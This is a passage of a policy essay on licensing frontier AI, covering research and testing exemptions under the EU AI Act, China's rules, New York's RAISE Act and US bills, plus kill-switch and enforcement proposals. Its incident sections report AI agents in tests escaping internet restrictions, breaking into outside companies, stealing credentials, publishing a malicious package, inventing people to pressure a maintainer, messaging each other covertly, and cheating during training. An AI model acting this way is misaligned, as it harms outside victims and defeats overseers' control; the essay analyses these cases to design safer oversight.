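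The final wording of Article 2(6) makes this difficult, because a company that plans to sell the result can't honestly claim a "sole" scientific purpose. Article 2(8) leaves more room because it doesn't require a scientific purpose, so a company doesn't have to pretend to have one or find a university partner. If internal use doesn't end the exemption, the company can keep calling its model unfinished while using it for valuable work. Colonna's warning therefore remains relevant mainly if Apollo Research is wrong about internal use.

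Wernick and Meding make almost the opposite complaint, that the exemptions are too narrow for honest researchers, who may lose them by publishing. Article 2(6) refers to putting AI into service but not to placing it on the market. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Uploading a model where Europeans can download it may count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. Wernick and Meding warn that such an upload could bring the rest of the project under the Act prematurely.

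A laboratory that published a high-risk system might have to manage its risks, keep technical records and maintain cybersecurity for as long as people used it, which few academic groups could afford. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for prohibited AI. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems, and it exempts general-purpose models from only some requirements.

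The best reply to Wernick and Meding is that a free academic upload isn't a "commercial activity". According to the European Commission's guide to its product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on the case, including how regularly the supplier provides products and with what intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count as commercial. Wernick and Meding answer that the AI Act also regulates public authorities, which would make little sense if "commercial" excluded everyone not trading for profit.

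That shows a university can have duties under the Act, but not that every upload creates them. A doctoral student who publishes one model with a paper has a good argument that this is not commerce, while a company's research laboratory that publishes a model every month has a much weaker one. The problem is also smaller than the fines suggest, since most academic models are neither high-risk nor powerful enough for the heaviest duties. A cautious university lawyer may still tell the student not to publish, and the knowledge would then be lost even if the lawyer was wrong. Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act influences research above 50%, though they base this largely on what happened under the EU's data protection law.

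One suggested remedy is for researchers to publish only a model's weights, without a website where people can try the model. This might avoid the high-risk duties, because those duties apply to systems. On this reading, the form of release that is harder to reverse would unfortunately bring fewer duties.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether a developer who wants to turn an exempt research model into a product must check the model's compliance all the way back to its origin, which they think would be impossible. It would certainly be hard without records, which exempt researchers have little reason to keep. They also think that the exemptions rely on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research, and they want clear safe harbours for researchers. A safe harbour could require a laboratory to keep basic records of its data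 and training in return for the exemption, which would cost much less than full compliance.

The two complaints are compatible. An exemption that ends at publication favours secrecy, because a university that shares its model takes on duties that a company can postpone by keeping its model private. Ending the exemption when real use begins, as Apollo Research thinks the Act already does, would stop a company from postponing those duties while it uses its model, but universities would still need a separate rule for publishing research.

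Researchers and companies have asked the European Commission how to apply both articles, especially in pre-clinical research and product development, according to the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Guidance would help with the easy cases, but it could not change the Act, so a court might still disagree with the Commission about what counts as internal use.

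### China, New York and two American bills

China's Interim Measures, which set up the filing system for public chatbots, have the simplest exemption. They do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes or other bodies that develop or use generative AI, for any purpose, without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A company could use a model to run its whole business, or sell access only to users abroad, and remain outside the Measures. This exemption makes sense if the main concern is chatbot output that reaches the Chinese public, but it provides no protection against theft or against harm caused by a model used inside the company.

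New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, instead exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, so a university that sold access to a frontier model could not rely on the exemption for those sales. A company could not claim the exemption by hiring professors. The exemption adds little risk at present, since hardly any university can afford to train a frontier model. It would matter more if training became much cheaper, or if a company donated a finished model to a university.

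S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, contains no exemption for research or testing. Its ban on deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so it doesn't apply to a company's internal use of its own model. But giving an independent laboratory access to look for dangerous abilities would probably count as deployment.

This definition would cause little trouble under S. 2938, which only requires the developer to take part in the government's evaluation programme. In a true licensing law it would be a serious mistake, because it would keep outside testers from the model until the authority had licensed it.

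The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, avoids this problem. Under the bill, a developer does not deploy a model by making it available to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. The testing laboratory could therefore start work before the developer had published its report on the model. But people may disagree about which purpose is "primary" if, for example, a bank gets early access to evaluate a model and also uses it every day to check its software.

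The FRONTIER Act does not treat internal use as deployment either, but it regulates it separately:

- A large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally.
- The company must send the Commerce Department a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
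- A very large frontier developer's outside assessor must examine internal use as well as release, and report at least every six months.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law makes the company wait for permission, but they show that legislators can exempt outside testing from the rules on release while still regulating some of what a company does before release.

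The House bill also has a small testing exemption in its incident-reporting rules. Developers must normally report when a model deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Without this exemption, companies would have to report successful tests and might run fewer of them. The exemption covers only deception, so a developer that lost control of the model during the same test would still have to file a report, generally within 72 hours.

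The FRONTIER Act could replace New York's rules. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

### One model under five laws

Suppose a very large company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers use the model to write code for their own AI research. The company then lets 500 volunteers try it at home for two weeks, gives the weights to a university for free, and then sells access to the public. Assume that both American bills have become law, that any grace periods have ended, and that the company and the university are wherever each law applies.

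| Step | EU AI Act | China | New York | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly exempt, but the company may have to notify the Commission | Exempt | No exemption for the company | Applies: the company must join the programme | Applies: the company needs a disclosure statement |
| Writing its own research code | Probably applies; unclear | Exempt | No exemption for the company | Not deployment, but the earlier duties continue | Applies through the rules on internal use |
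| Outside volunteers | Testing exemption probably lost; further duties unclear | Unclear | No exemption for the company | Probably deployment | Not deployment if the main purpose is evaluation |
| Weights to a university | Probably applies; unclear | Exempt | Exempts the university's academic research, but not the company | Deployment | Depends on what the university does with them |
| Selling access | Applies | Applies | Applies | Deployment | Deployment |

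The EU column is less simple at the training step than Article 2(8) suggests. Pistillo notes that the exemption might cover all of the planning, pretraining and later training, or only some of it. Article 52 also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. This model will use 20 times as many, so the company should know well before training ends. The company could argue that Article 2(8) frees it from notifying anyone until release, but then the words "will pass" would have little purpose.

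Both American bills apply from the start of training. S. 2938 applies because beginning the training run makes the company a developer. The FRONTIER Act prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and whom to contact, but contains nothing about the model's dangers, so the requirement is registration rather than a licence to train. New York's university exemption does not help the company at this or any later step, though its duties at each step depend on the law's other provisions.

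When the engineers begin using the model, the EU position depends on the dispute over "purely internal processes". The company will probably argue that the code isn't essential to any product. That argument becomes harder to make once the company uses the code to train a successor it plans to sell. China's Measures still don't apply. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest on this point, since it explicitly mentions internal use.

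The volunteers' use of the model is the most uncertain part of this case. They use it at home for ordinary tasks, which looks like real-world testing, and Article 2(8) doesn't exempt that. But the conditions for such tests were written for high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one, so the company may have lost its exemption without taking on any specific testing duties. It may also have placed the model on the market by supplying it for free, especially if it hopes the volunteers will become customers. If the volunteers were testing a tool for screening job applicants on real candidates, the company would clearly need an approved plan or a place in a sandbox.

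China's Measures do not specify how many outsiders count as "the public". Five hundred volunteers chosen by a company might not, but a trial open to anyone who signs up on a website probably would be open to the public. Under S. 2938, a court would be unlikely to accept the argument that the model never left the company's custody because volunteers use it over the internet and the weights stay on the company's servers. That argument would exempt nearly every chatbot on sale. The FRONTIER Act exempts a trial from its release rules if the trial is mainly an evaluation. A two-week trial with questionnaires would qualify, but a "beta test" with five million users and advertising should not.

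The EU's scientific exemption doesn't cover giving the weights to a university, even though this looks like the most scientific of the five steps. The company built the model to sell, so it did not develop it for the sole purpose of science, whatever the university does with it. The gift probably places the model on the market, unless the company can show that the gift had nothing to do with its business. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the gift counts as deployment depends on the research project. It doesn't if computer scientists probe the model for hidden flaws, because they are evaluating it, but it probably does if biologists use the model to design proteins. The company would have to find out the planned use before sending the weights, and would have no reliable way to prevent other uses afterwards.

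The university could also have duties of its own. S. 2938 counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce as a developer, with no exception for academics. If the university fine-tuned the model and licensed the result to a local firm, it would have to join the federal programme or face the same daily fines as a large company. New York's exemption would not cover the deal either, because licensing a model to a firm is not academic research.

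All five laws apply once the company sells access to the public. If a licence were required only at this last step, the authority could refuse the sale, but by then the company's engineers might have used the model to build its successor, and the university would still have the weights.

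## Harm inside research and testing settings, and proposals to narrow the exemptions

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI models had broken into real companies' computer systems during tests. Most of the tests took place before release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did the most damage. A licence required only at release would have done little to prevent these incidents, which is a good reason to put conditions on testing. But there is also reason not to make testing too difficult, because the tests exposed faults that developers had missed.

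### What happened during the tests

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened during exercises that require a model to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The testers told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises.

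- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort the exercise.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.
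- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It reached two of the three victims before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything. At first the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model faults. By September it also blamed the models, because they had explained away signs that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

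In a similar case, a model Meta was developing entered another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a mistake with internet access, according to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. A release licence would not have applied because the model was still in development.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven models over 122 test runs. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It found no harm from the unsanctioned actions.

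The most serious case occurred in OpenAI's laboratory in July, while the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) later found that they had also used four accounts on other services.

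On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that the company resumed on 1 October and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

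| Test | Had the developer released the model? | Who was affected | Would a release licence have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | No for the research model and the early Opus 4.6; the others happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release | At least three companies, plus the systems that installed the package | No |
| Meta | No, it was still in development | One outside organisation | No |
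| AISI | Yes, but not in the form tested | A software maintainer and other people the agents contacted | Only if its terms covered outside tests |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No for the main model; yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part | Hugging Face, users of other services, and OpenAI itself | Not to the main model |
| OpenAI, 20 September | No, it was in training | No known victim | No |

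GPT-5.6 Sol was public by the time of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards. A licensing authority would normally approve a model for release with its safeguards on. A release licence would not have helped in either of the cases that involved released models unless it also set terms for running the model without those safeguards.

### Stronger models that stay inside the company

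Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. In August Anthropic revealed a "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates in its normal research.

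Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a 24 November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest models were safe enough for the public. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

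A release licence would not apply to a model that a company never releases. It could even encourage companies to keep models internal, because the harder it is to get permission to release a model, the more attractive it becomes to use it privately and sell what it produces.

Somebody could also steal an unreleased model's weights. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the thief might get a more dangerous model than customers would, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. Anthropic decided this spring that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*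 (2026).

A careless test can make theft easier. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and an outsider who took over those agents or copied their methods might have gained the same access.

### Why testers need room

The evidence for a licence has to come from tests, and some of the most useful tests look reckless. Developers and AISI switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them. If the law allowed tests only with the safeguards on, officials would learn how well the safeguards worked but not what an attacker could do after getting past them.

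The number of tests is also very large. If an official spent one minute approving each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, the job would take 2,350 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The authority could approve whole programmes of tests, but researchers often change a test after seeing the first results, and might then need permission again.

Outside researchers would find strict conditions harder to meet than the big developers would. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead during development, and predicts that the cost will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A university group might be able to pay for the extra computing, but it could hardly move 150 engineers to security or keep somebody on call all night. If the law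 required this of everyone, most testing would end up inside the companies that make the models.

Strict rules can also delay safety research. In August, OpenAI still had many research jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It prioritized moving its safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, so the hold evidently affected that work too.

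Some safety research needs dangerous models. After its incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while the company's ordinary models never did. This is useful evidence that cheating during training can lead to much worse behaviour. A law that banned making unlicensed models with dangerous tendencies would have prevented the experiment.

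Tests can also prevent a bad release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI learned this without a break-in to any outsider's systems.

Anthropic's incidents give weaker support to the argument that harm in a test can reveal a fault before release. The company found the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 runs on 24 July, when customers were already using both models, and did not find the January run until August. Its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. A test reveals a fault in time only if somebody reads the results, which is a reason to require review as a condition of the exemption.

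Anthropic did learn something from using the real internet, though. In a later simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the models correctly believed the setting was fake. A perfectly sealed test may therefore give less reliable results. But Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, whereas volunteers in a drug trial normally consent to the risk. The case for a broad exemption is strong for work that stays inside the laboratory and much weaker for work that can reach outsiders.

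### Scherer's rule for uncertified systems

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, is one of the earliest detailed proposals for certifying AI, and it addresses testing. Under the proposal, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could still sell uncertified ones. The companies behind a certified system would pay for harm only if they had been negligent. Those behind an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them.

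Developers would have to test their systems and submit the results when applying for certification. Strict liability might discourage this testing, since the systems would not yet be certified. Scherer therefore wanted the agency to define settings in which researchers could work on uncertified AI without facing strict liability.

The exemption would depend on where the research took place, like the exemption for laboratories that keep dangerous animals. This causes problems if the system gets out. OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environment might well have met the agency's definition, and Hugging Face would then have had to prove that OpenAI was negligent. It would be fairer to end the protection as soon as the system acts on anyone outside the approved setting. OpenAI would then have had to pay for the damage however careful it had been.

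Strict liability would not help victims who don't know they are victims, as the two companies didn't until Anthropic told them about the break-ins. It should therefore come with a duty to tell people what happened.

### Conditions that could replace the licence

Drug, aircraft and animal law offer patterns for a narrower exemption, under which testing needs no licence but has to meet some conditions:

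| Condition | Older pattern | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before testing | Drug trials: a plan and a 30-day wait | The developer describes a programme of tests, and officials may object |
| Approved facilities | Laboratory animals: a licence for the establishment | Officials inspect the laboratory's isolation and monitoring |
| Limits on internet access | Experimental aircraft: an assigned test area | No outside connection without a specific reason |
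| Caps on users or duration | Drug trials: a small first phase; aircraft: a stated number of flights or amount of time | A limit on outside users, running time or computing |
| Incident reports | Drug trials: reports within seven or 15 days | Reports of escapes and unauthorised access, even without a known victim |
| Outside review | Drug trials: an ethics committee; dangerous animals: a vet's inspection | Independent experts examine the plan and the results |
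| Loss of the exemption on internal deployment | Experimental aircraft: no paying passengers | A licence before staff use the model for ordinary work |

The 2026 incidents are a warning against approving a facility and then trusting it. AISI, a government body, and Irregular both specialise in these tests. Willison (2026) pointed out that Irregular's environments figured in break-ins disclosed by both OpenAI and Anthropic. A yearly inspection would probably have passed both AISI and Irregular. Inspections are more useful if testers must also repeat the important checks before each programme begins.

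Anthropic has written a private version of such rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default the model has no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may access. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond what is allowed.

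Whether an exercise can be solved matters a great deal. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another while breaking into other systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Limiting internet access is the most direct way to protect outsiders, and AISI now requires a specific reason for granting access. But the limit is hard to enforce. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, then had AI agents look for weaknesses in them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An assigned test area works for aircraft because a pilot can see the boundary and wants to stay inside it. For AI, the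 law would have to require regular attempts to break out of the test environment.

Time limits are easier to check. The Mythos 5 run took 1,881 actions, and the model published its malicious package at around the 1,400th. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so if the model worked at a steady pace, a six-hour limit would have ended the run before publication. But a real attacker can let a model work for days, and testers would learn little about that danger from a six-hour test. The law could instead require someone to review a run before it continues past six hours.

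Reporting rules need care because companies might stop looking for problems that could be used against them. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face case was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The FAA waives some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for companies that report quickly, without protecting them from victims' claims.

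Voluntary outside review has begun. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations to assess its safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors have no access to the company's internal messages, and that Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees who are not on an approved list. More importantly, these assessors investigate and report, whereas the ethics committee for a drug trial can refuse to let the trial begin.

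The proposal to end the exemption when internal deployment begins is aimed at models like Model 2. It would not have affected any of the incidents above, which all happened during tests or training. OpenAI already separates research from internal deployment and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the other, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A law could use the same dividing line and have officials make the decision. Anthropic could still call Model 2 exploratory, but it would need permission to have the model write the company's code.

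Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, and that a central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In effect, OpenAI licenses its own experiments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

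The strictest conditions do not need to apply to universities in most cases. Anthropic's rules cover outside cyber tests of models with reduced safeguards, but not customers who use a model with its safeguards on. A law could similarly reserve its strictest conditions for frontier models that run with reduced safeguards and have tools for acting on other systems. A doctoral student who studies a public chatbot's answers would have nothing to file. A university that wanted to test an unprotected frontier model could do so in a developer's or government's secure facility, though it would then depend on the host's permission.

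### The Hugging Face incident under these conditions

Advance notice would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would have described a highly isolated test environment with one connection for installing software, and in the spring of 2026 most officials would have considered that cautious. The company's laboratory would probably have passed an inspection for the same reason. A limit on users would have made no difference because there were no users, and a time limit on each run would have helped only a little, since the agents left notes that later agents found and used.

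A stricter limit on connections could have prevented the incident. The agents reached the internet through the online service that supplied their software packages. Rules that covered every service the agents could reach, as OpenAI's now do, would have closed that route. An outside reviewer with enough time and computing power might also have found the weakness before the agents did. In October, METR and Redwood Research, both safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

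A duty to report incidents had an even better chance of working, because OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July.

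A seven-day reporting deadline, like the one for drug trials, would have gotten a report to officials by early June, more than five weeks before the break-in. The officials would also have needed the power to halt the tests, as the FDA can with a clinical hold, and enough expertise to see what the messages meant. An overworked official might have accepted a quick repair, as OpenAI did. Live monitoring would have been a useful second protection. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert, although by then its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days.

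A hold in June might have delayed OpenAI's cyber tests by several weeks. After the break-in, the company paused some of its training for two weeks anyway, and in late September it stopped work on its most capable models until 1 October.

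## Detecting and punishing unlicensed models

Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from reports that developers chose to publish. A company that was breaking a licensing law would be unlikely to publish such reports. Officials would have to find an unlicensed model some other way, prove that the law covers it, get somebody to switch it off, and penalise the developer.

### Finding the model

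An unlicensed model sold to the public is easy to find, because an official can open an account. Training runs, and models that only a company's own staff use, are much harder to find.

| Source of information | What officials could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Which customers rent large numbers of chips, and for how long | Runs spread over several sites; small runs; a developer's own data centre, if only commercial hosts have to report |
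| Chip makers and owners | Who bought the chips and where they are | What the chips are calculating, and for whom |
| The developer's filings | Models, test results and internal use | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Employees | Secret training runs and false statements | Whatever people are too frightened to report |
| Inspections | Training records, weights and security | Companies that nobody thought to inspect |

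A data centre can estimate the size of a training run from its own records:

operations ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 145 days. If hosts had to report customers of this size, officials would have months of warning.

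But the developer could rent 4,000 chips from each of five hosts. Each host would supply only 2 × 10^25 operations, and officials would have to realise that five customers, perhaps under different names, were training one model. However, the sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, which would slow the training and create network traffic that somebody might notice.

Small training runs are even harder to detect. Training a distilled model with 10^24 operations would take only 200 of the same chips running for 145 days, and 200 chips fit in one room. Hosts could report every customer that size, but officials would get a very long list of mostly harmless projects. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, would have the Energy Department propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, but the bill would not set up that monitoring.

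Officials can also track the chips, though this can be slow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected chip smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That would help show whether a chip had left the building, but not who was using it over the internet.

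Outsiders may learn of a secret training run only if an employee reports it. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would set up a confidential channel for reports from developers and the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies in effect that employees could use the public channel, but that the bill would not protect their jobs afterwards.

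Both have a point. The channel accepts reports of "critical safety incidents", such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model. It doesn't cover training a model without filing the required statement, which is a violation but not such an incident. Officials would also have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public. The same sponsors' discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did include whistleblower protections. The LessWrong post calls for restoring them, partly because employees could not have signed those rights away.

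The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security demand documents and take testimony under oath. It mentions on-site inspections only to check that a company has obeyed an order. The FRONTIER Act would give the independent assessors of very large developers access to staff and systems, so they might well find an undeclared model. Smaller companies would not have these assessors.

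### Proving that the law covers it

If officials obtain a model's weights, they can use a hash to check whether the file is an exact copy of a known model. They can't tell from the file how much computing went into training the model, so they need the developer's logs or the host's bills. A developer could delete its logs, but a licensing law could require developers to keep them and let a court presume that any missing logs would have shown a violation.

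The Kill Switch Act would make this stage harder than it needs to be. It covers systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. The 145-day run above took about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour, so the bill would cover the model, but only $97 million at $1.40 an hour, which is below the threshold. Depending on which date's price officials use, a model could no longer be covered because chips had become cheaper to rent.

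The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a newly released one could not qualify, because it earned nothing the year before. Officials would presumably count the company's earlier models too. The department must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and could settle the question then. Until it does, a company facing a large fine would raise it.

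### Switching off a hosted model

If a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can shut it down for all users. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep that ability. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no current law guarantees it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

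Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and that the government would get neither its own switch nor direct access to the servers. The department could also order milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps matter if a hospital or power company depends on the model. After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed.

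Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that any of this would work in a real emergency. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about the speed. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm about the Hugging Face break-in eight days after the agents got in, and officials would usually learn of a break-in later than the company. But the developer also needs a working kill switch, as the failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September showed.

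If a developer refused to obey, officials could turn to whoever owned the chips. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, so it would probably cover a cloud company that had seen the order and kept the model running.

### Weights that anyone can download

Taking down a download page does not affect copies people already have, and an order against the developer and its partners would not bind those people. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it probably would not cover a developer that only published weights. Lieu argues in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking companies.

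Open-weight models also limit what a national licence can achieve by restricting closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a US authority had refused to let a company release a new frontier model on 9 November, and the gap stayed the same, anyone could have downloaded something about as capable by early February. If the authority had instead started a 60-day review on 9 November, two of those three months would have passed before it reached a decision.

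By the same calculation, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A US licence requirement for open releases could therefore keep an American model off the internet when a better Chinese one was already online.

Three months is only a rough guide to how long a licence would delay a particular danger. Two models can have similar overall scores even when one is much better at hacking. The gap might grow if the American model stayed off the market, because rivals could not train their models on its answers. Chinese developers might also stop publishing their best weights, or their government might make them stop.

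Supporters of licensing can reply that a three-month delay is worth having. If officials shared the refused model with people who defend computer systems, they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. They might have more than three months, since METR estimates that internal models have a two-month lead. Defenders would get the same head start with each new generation of models. A head start would help less with dangers that take years to reduce, such as a shortage of vaccines or old control systems in factories.

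The authority could also require a licence to host an open-weight model or to use one in a business. This would cut ordinary use quickly, because most people would rent access from hosting companies, which officials can identify and fine. Criminals could still run the model on chips rented abroad, while a law-abiding security firm without a licence would lose a tool that its opponents had. The authority would therefore need to license defensive work generously and check that applicants were doing it.

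### Fines

All three bills set fines by the day.

| Bill | Ordinary violation, per day | Disobeying an emergency order, per day |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million | No emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act | Usually up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million | Up to $20 million |

S. 2938 sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. A university that broke the law for a month would owe at least $30 million, even if it had misunderstood the rules. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to consider how much the company was to blame, its record, and whether it had admitted the violation. Companies would also avoid penalties for technical defects they corrected within 30 days of discovering them, which is lenient for a defect as serious as a shutdown switch that doesn't work.

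Even fines this large may not deter a large developer. Suppose a company expects to gain $200 million from using an unlicensed model internally for 30 days. At $1 million a day, it would owe $30 million, far less than its gain. At $10 million a day, it would owe $300 million, but with a 50% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $150 million, still less than its gain.

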